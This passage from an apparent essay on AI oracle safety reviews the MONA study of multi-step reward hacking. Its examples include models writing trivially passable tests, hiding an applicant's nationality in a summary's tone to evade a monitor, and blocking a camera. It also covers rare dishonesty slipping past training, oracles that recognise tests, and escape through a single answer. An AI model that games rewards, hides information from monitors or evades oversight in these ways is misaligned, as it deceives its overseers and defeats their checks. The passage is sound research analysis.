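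Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode. This is reassuring about what training favours, but it does not establish what goals a particular network will have once it converges.

Random erasures offer some protection against an oracle with the wrong goal, because it cannot tell which answers will be erased and used for training. They work much better against frequent misbehavior than against rare misbehavior. If the city erased one answer in 100, a million questions would yield about 10,000 training episodes, plenty to correct an oracle that slanted every forecast. But an oracle that was dishonest in only one answer out of 10,000 would give 100 dishonest answers to the same million questions. People would read about 99 of them, and training would correct about one. If a single answer could free the oracle, as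 Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, the correction would probably come too late.

### Experiments with short-sighted training

Researchers have since tested whether training with a short horizon leads to short-sighted behavior. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action earns no improper reward by itself but sets up a later action that does.

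Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation because it trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. For an action at the first step, the total is

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

usually with later rewards counting for less. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the same action only on

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to make long plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

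The researchers built three environments in which a system could cheat over several steps:

| Task | How the system can cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but very easy to pass | Learned to cheat; high reward, poor programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | Learned to cheat; scored higher than an honest system could | Scored about as well as possible without the nationality |
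| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then push in both | Learned to cheat when the horizon was long enough | Pushed in one box |

The language model in the first two tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence how the model learned to take the first. Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming experiment ten times with each method and the loan experiment five times. They confirmed that models under both methods tried the cheating strategies, so MONA did not succeed merely because its models never came across them.

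The loan experiment is the most relevant to oracles. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained in the ordinary way rarely triggered the monitor, but it learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

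In the camera task, each box in the hole earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01. An honest solution that took 10 moves would earn 0.9 points, while a dishonest one that took 30 would earn 1.7, so a system that maximized its total score over the whole episode would cheat. Cheating became more likely as the researchers lengthened the horizon. A very short horizon worked well only when the overseer's estimates were good. With poor estimates, the system needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but the researchers could still find one that gave good performance without cheating.

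The cheating returned in one variation, where Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They passed the model's summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the summary according to the decision that followed. The model was still short-sighted, but it learned to steer the decision-maker by conveying the nationality through the summary's tone. An oracle rewarded for answers that people read is in a similar position, except that its reader is a person instead of a second AI. The result supports Armstrong and O'Rourke's decision to give the counterfactual oracle no reward for such answers, and to let the low-bandwidth oracle choose only from text that people have written.

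The experiments show that removing the reward for a long-term strategy can stop a model from learning it, but not that the model has no long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA might still pursue hacks that training never encouraged if it had acquired a "character" in some other way. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or, in the programming task, writing code that looks up the expected outputs. For an oracle with one answer per episode, a manipulative answer is a single step, so a short horizon alone would not prevent it. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems, since it may sacrifice good strategies that overseers can't recognise in advance.

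Later work on horizons is more about how long agents persist than about their goals. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that work at a computer's command line after training on horizons of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. On one task that involved a text editor, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but across all tasks, 89% of the 8K agent's successful runs finished within 20 rounds, compared with 81% of the 16K agent's. On a simple programming task, the 16K agent often had a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting fault. Training on longer tasks had made the agent slower to stop, but this happened within a single task and is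 not evidence that the agent had goals that lasted beyond it.

Longer training does not necessarily correct a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents whose learned goal fits their reward in training but not elsewhere. In the game Cheese on a Dish, an agent that should look for the cheese can do well by looking for the dish, except in the occasional level that separates them. When such levels were rare, 1.5 billion steps of training on randomly chosen levels reduced the problem less than 200 million steps of most alternative methods. The alternatives looked for levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible score, so they found more of the levels that separate the cheese from the dish.

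An episode would be informative if the river oracle could move the water or alter the judge's record during it. Its engineers try hard to prevent such episodes, so the better their safeguards are, the less they can learn from the training record about what the oracle would do without those safeguards. They could simulate episodes with a fake leak in the box and see whether the oracle used it. This would catch a careless oracle but might miss one that recognised the test.

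### "Engineering cleverness"

In 2019, one critic complained that designs like the counterfactual oracle rely on winning a game of "engineering cleverness" against a superintelligent system that would otherwise be dangerous. The critic thought it very likely that the designers would forget an unusual case or be unable to see it at all. Another participant replied that this seemed to describe all of AI safety, and asked what would not count as such a game.

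The critic answered that some ideas make a system less likely to work against people in the first place. The critic thought a proposal should explain why manipulation happens and give principled reasons to think it removes the cause. The critic's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants while helping them get it. The critic did not expect its inventors' version to work in general, but valued the attempt to give the AI a reason to cooperate.

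The other participant argued that manipulation arises because outputs can affect the world before anyone scores them, and that hiding the answer until it has been scored removes the cause. The critic objected that this only moved the problem to the judge.

In the river example, both of them have a point. The design removes a reason for the oracle to manipulate its readers. It would gain nothing by deceiving even a very gullible flood officer, so nobody has to foresee every trick it might try. But the oracle would still gain from interfering with the gauge or the judge, and the city depends on good engineering to stop it. The approved list depends even more on careful work.

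The critic's demand for a principled reason is hardest to meet for a trained oracle. Changing the reward removes the motive to manipulate readers only if the oracle's goal matches its reward, and none of the designs includes a way to check whether it does.
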